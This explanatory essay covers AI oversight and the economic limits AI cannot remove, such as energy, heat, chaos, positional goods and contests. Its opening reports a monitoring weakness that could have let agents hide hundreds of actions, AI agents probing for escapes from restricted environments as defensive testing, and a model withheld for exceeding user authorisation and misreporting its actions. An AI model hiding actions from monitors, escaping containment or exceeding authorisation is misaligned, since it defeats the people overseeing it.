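Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources towards safety during its August pause. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done.

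In these cases, oversight alone was the bottleneck. OpenAI stopped even though it had the chips, the staff and a model to train. But the delays were short compared with the years it takes to build a chip factory. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that the company used, and engineers fixed them before training resumed. So AI supplied some of the oversight that OpenAI had lacked when it stopped training.

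It is hard to tell how far OpenAI had solved the problem when it resumed training. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had reviewed its internal monitoring earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it actually uses, but they had not verified this when they reported in October.

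Some employees think much longer pauses are necessary. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed people who say that AI's power is outgrowing people's ability to control it. They disagree about whether the companies can fix this or should stop training new models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called on 22 November for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. As of 24 November, neither company had announced a general halt, and OpenAI was still releasing other models.

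### Who answers for the decision?

AI may become very good at finding faults, but that would not give it the authority to accept a risk on other people's behalf. The law usually gives that authority to people or organisations, and makes them liable if they misuse it.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that Bodkin and colleagues cite as a precedent, separates checking from responsibility. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify its financial reports, and they can go to prison if they knowingly certify false ones. The company must also hire an outside auditor, who may not keep its books, and a public board inspects auditing firms. AI could examine every transaction more thoroughly than any accountant, but the two officers would still have to sign. The law also addresses the question of who checks the checker, by ending the chain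 of checks with a public body and with people who can be punished.

Copying this arrangement for AI would be difficult. Accountants know the principles of the systems they audit, but nobody fully understands how an advanced AI model produces its behaviour, so executives would be certifying the safety of something they couldn't fully explain.

The European Union's AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand what the systems can and can't do. These rules don't apply yet, and Bodkin and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify how much overseers must understand. The Act is more exact about systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A more accurate system wouldn't remove that requirement, though it might persuade legislators to remove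 it.

### Is human approval a bottleneck to remove?

One argument for removing human approval is that it is often a formality. At He and colleagues' company, about half of all changes received a human approval with no comment. If reviewers approve work without reading it, they add delay and very little safety. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, describes a final stage of AI adoption in which hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, Claude starts most of them, and people step in only when something unusual happens. Where AI checks are demonstrably better than human ones, requiring human approval could let through more mistakes as well as cause delays.

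Others think that catching mistakes is only part of the purpose of oversight. An accurate AI could tell a town what a data centre would do to its electricity bills, but the residents might still want to decide whether to accept the centre. A 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety holds that people must explicitly approve, and take part in, any step by which an AI copies or improves itself. On this view, removing human approval would defeat the purpose of oversight even if the AI made no errors. Both sides have the same reason to object to empty approvals. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without understanding "meaningless", so they want to test whether people understand what they approve.

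A compromise would be to automate routine checks and have people make a small number of important decisions, such as whether to train or release a new model. These decisions would take relatively little time at first. Suppose a company takes 12 weeks to develop a model and two weeks to decide whether to release it, so the decision takes 14% of the total. If AI makes development ten times faster, the total falls from 14 weeks to 3.2, and the decision takes more than 60% of it. However fast development becomes, the company can't release models more than seven times as often as before unless it shortens or skips the decision.

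Whether that is too slow depends on what people want from AI, and more intelligence can't settle it for them. But a competitor that skipped the two weeks could release models 2.7 times as often. If people want to keep making these decisions themselves, they will probably need rules that apply to every company.

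## What would stay scarce however capable AI became?

If people insist on making certain decisions themselves, their approval will stay scarce however capable AI becomes. Other things might stay scarce because physics limits them, because nobody can predict or calculate well enough, because they are valuable only while few people have them, or because rivals undo each other's gains. Any of these scarcities could be permanent, though not all would hold back the rest of the economy.

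### Energy, heat and the speed of light

A computer that erases one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) calculate in *Photons = Tokens* that AI models use about 5 × 10¹⁹ times the minimum energy for each token. But their minimum covers only the dozen or so bits in the token itself, and producing a token takes about a trillion arithmetic operations. Better chips alone could therefore close only a small part of the gap.

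Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate a more practical limit. They add up the energy a chip needs to switch its transistors reliably, charge the wires between them and make up for leakage. They conclude that conventional chips could become roughly 200 times as efficient as those of 2023. Efficiency has been doubling about every 2.7 years, so at that pace chips would reach the limit in about 20 years. Reversible logic, which avoids erasing information, might go further, but it would need a very different kind of chip. Software probably has more room to improve. Forethought, a research group, estimates that better software could make compute about 10¹³ times as effective before reaching physical limits.

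The speed of light also limits computers. Light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100 chip, so the parts of a fast processor have to sit close together, which makes it harder to remove their heat.

Heat could eventually limit the whole economy, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming from

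ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1,

where *T₀* is the Earth's present temperature (288 kelvin), *Q* is waste heat per square metre, *S* is incoming sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre) and *A* is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects (about 0.3). Waste heat is now only 0.04 watts per square metre. By this formula, it would have to rise about 500-fold to warm the Earth by 6°C, a rise that one study they cite thinks might be enough to cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. Solar panels add less heat, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the Earth anyway. With perfect panels, the same amount of energy would cause about 70% less warming.

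### Growth cannot continue for 8,000 years

In his blog essay *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky argues that even ordinary growth has to end. If output grew by 2% a year, in 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times as large as today. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's.

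Some readers replied that value can grow without more matter, as when someone writes a better song. Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, accepts that his argument is not a proof. But he asks readers to imagine one person for every atom in the galaxy, each enjoying a year in which every second is worth as much as the world now produces in a year. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach that total value in about 9,150 years. It is much easier to believe that the value people can get from an atom has some limit than that growth could continue past this point.

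Karnofsky also cites an analysis which found that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would match the sun's entire output within 1,400 years and that of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500. The table shows how long it would take to reach these limits, and Balbi and Lingam's, at two other growth rates.

| Limit | Increase from today | Time at 2% a year (years) | Time at 30% a year (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
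| Waste heat warms the Earth by 6°C | Energy use × 500 | 310 | 24 |
| People use the sun's entire output | Energy use × 7 × 10¹³ | 1,600 | 120 |
| People use the output of every star in the galaxy | Energy use × 5 × 10²⁴ | 2,900 | 220 |
| Each atom in the galaxy supports today's economy | Output × 10⁷⁰ | 8,100 | 610 |

At 2% growth, all these limits are centuries away. At 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, heat becomes a serious problem within a generation. Energy use would first have to grow 500-fold, so heat could not stop explosive growth from starting, but it could soon end that growth. Growth could then continue only if people produced more without using more energy, or moved industry into space.

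The speed of light would limit expansion into space. If people spread out at that speed through evenly scattered stars, the volume they could reach would grow with the cube of time. After 300 years it would be growing by only about 1% a year.

### Problems that more intelligence barely helps with

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring the weather 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, and another 1,000-fold improvement adds only about 20 more. A more intelligent forecaster could not make up for the missing measurements.

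But people can often control what they cannot predict. A reader replying to an essay by the economist Noah Smith on his blog, Noahpinion, pointed out that many machines work by correcting small deviations quickly, without a detailed model of what they control. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast. Chaos is therefore a greater obstacle to predicting storms than to running factories.

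Some calculations also become exponentially harder as they get larger. Another reader of Noahpinion gave planning and scheduling as examples. If each additional delivery doubles the work of finding the best route, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more deliveries. But another reply noted that computers routinely solve very large cases of one famously hard problem, because difficulty varies from case to case. A delivery company also doesn't need the perfect route. If its current route is 2% too long, perfect planning would save at most 2% of the distance.

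### Does intelligence have diminishing returns?

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks intelligence has an optimum. In posts that Smith quotes on Noahpinion, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio and compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly spherical. He accepts that the smartest people have not quite reached the optimum and that machines will have more speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from ordinary computers.

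Randomness is one limit on how accurate predictions can be, however capable AI becomes. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, nobody can predict it correctly more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think many important tasks have a limit like this and that people already perform close to it. For example, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections.

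Smith thinks AI could transform the economy even if it runs into diminishing returns. Companies can run as many copies of an AI as they have computers for. AI could also learn skills that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. No single employee knows how to make them, because the many small techniques involved are spread across the workforce. Smith suggests that AI could learn such techniques from cameras and sensors. It might also find patterns in nature that are too complicated for people to understand, much as language models learned to write without anyone discovering simple laws of language.

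Smith admits that all this is speculative. One reader objected that a record of what workers do doesn't show why they do it, and that computers, like other capital, wear out and bring diminishing returns. But Smith's point about copies answers much of Chollet's argument. Clearing a bottleneck in transformers or housing takes many engineers and builders, who need to be competent but don't have to be geniuses. If Chollet is right, the chain argument has to rely more on the quantity of AI labour and less on brilliant ideas that make experiments unnecessary.

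### Things that lose their value when everyone has them

A positional good is valuable for its rank or exclusiveness. If 100 flats overlook a park and everyone in the city becomes ten times richer, there are still 100 flats. Their price rises until only 100 households are willing to pay it. AI could help build more homes elsewhere, or make other neighbourhoods more attractive, but it can't give everyone the best view in the city.

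Imas adds goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them. Starbucks tried to automate more of its coffee-making, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. In experiments by Imas and Kristóf Madarász, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, would not be able to get it. The participants were anonymous, so they were not showing off. In another experiment, where people bid for art prints, making a print the only copy raised the value of human-made art by 44%, but AI-made art by only 21%.

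Producing more cannot make these goods less scarce, because a second copy makes the first less exclusive, and robots do not add to the hours people have. But the art experiment measures exclusiveness, which may have little to do with why people want a human teacher or nurse.

A simple model by the economist Phil Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), shows how such services could come to dominate spending. A person's satisfaction is

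10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ),

where *K* is the quantity of goods that machines make and *L* is the quantity of human services. Suppose *L* stays at 1. When *K* is 1, human services take 9% of spending. When *K* is 5, they take 52%, and when *K* is 10, they take 99%. People have so many machine-made goods by then that another one is worth almost nothing to them.

In this example, machines can keep making more goods even though human services are scarce. Official growth figures would still fall, because statisticians weight each product by its share of spending. Once machine-made goods account for 1% of spending, doubling their output raises measured growth by only about one percentage point.

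Trammell doubts that this will happen, because inventors keep creating new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses and cheese and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Arts, entertainment and recreation still make up only 1.1% of the American economy. Human services also take time to enjoy, and people may prefer to spend that time on better entertainment from machines.

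Imas replies that past households bought factory goods because they were too poor to pay for craftsmanship. His claim is also narrower than the one Trammell disputes, since he accepts that workers' share of total income may fall. The historical evidence favors Trammell on how much people will spend on human services, but both expect human time to remain limited.

### Owners who refuse and rivals who fight back

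AI may help a company make a landowner a better offer, but the landowner can still refuse. If the company used AI to override the refusal, it would be proceeding without the landowner's consent.

*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) models who gets paid when there is more compute than AI can use. If every task still needs a human act, such as taking responsibility for the result, all the income goes to workers. If AI can work without people, the income goes to whoever owns the problems worth solving. New problems become available as long as preparing one for AI costs less than the solution is worth.

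Conflict is different because each side's success creates a problem for the other. If a company uses AI to find and fix flaws in its software, an attacker can use AI to find the ones the company missed. Trammell calls the resources used in such struggles, such as weapons, lawyers and advertising, "contest goods."

Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their total spending. If one spends *x* and the other *y*, the first expects to gain

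Vx/(x + y) − x.

Each side does best by spending a quarter of the prize's value, so together they spend half of it. Abundance elsewhere doesn't end the contest. If AI makes weapons ten times cheaper, both sides buy ten times as many for the same money, and each still has a 50% chance of winning. If economic growth makes the prize ten times more valuable, they spend ten times as much.

Other contests work differently. Trammell suggests that once both sides in a lawsuit have enough lawyers, the evidence may decide the case, so extra lawyers add nothing. In war, a slightly larger force might become almost certain to win, which would give both sides a reason to keep spending more. Encryption favours the defender, because adding one bit to a key doubles the work of trying every possible key but adds almost no work for the user.

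Rivals could also agree to spend less, but each would have to trust the other or be able to check the other's spending. A reader of Noahpinion suggested that AI may make countries and companies better at organising themselves without helping them cooperate with each other.

### Can growth continue alongside permanent scarcity?

Physical limits mean that AI cannot keep removing every bottleneck forever. But the economy could grow hundreds of times larger before reaching those limits, so they are almost no help in predicting whether AI can overcome a shortage of chips or clinical trials in the next few decades.

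They do mean that accelerating growth on Earth would not last long. A 500-fold increase in energy use is only about nine doublings. If each took three years, all nine would take 27 years. If the first took three years and each later one took half as long as the one before, all nine would take less than six years.

AI will still need human labour where customers want a person to do the work, and permission where an owner can refuse. As with athletics, this need not slow growth, but a landowner can delay a power station if its power line has to cross their field. Conflict could do more damage, because it uses chips, electricity and engineers that could otherwise help clear other bottlenecks.
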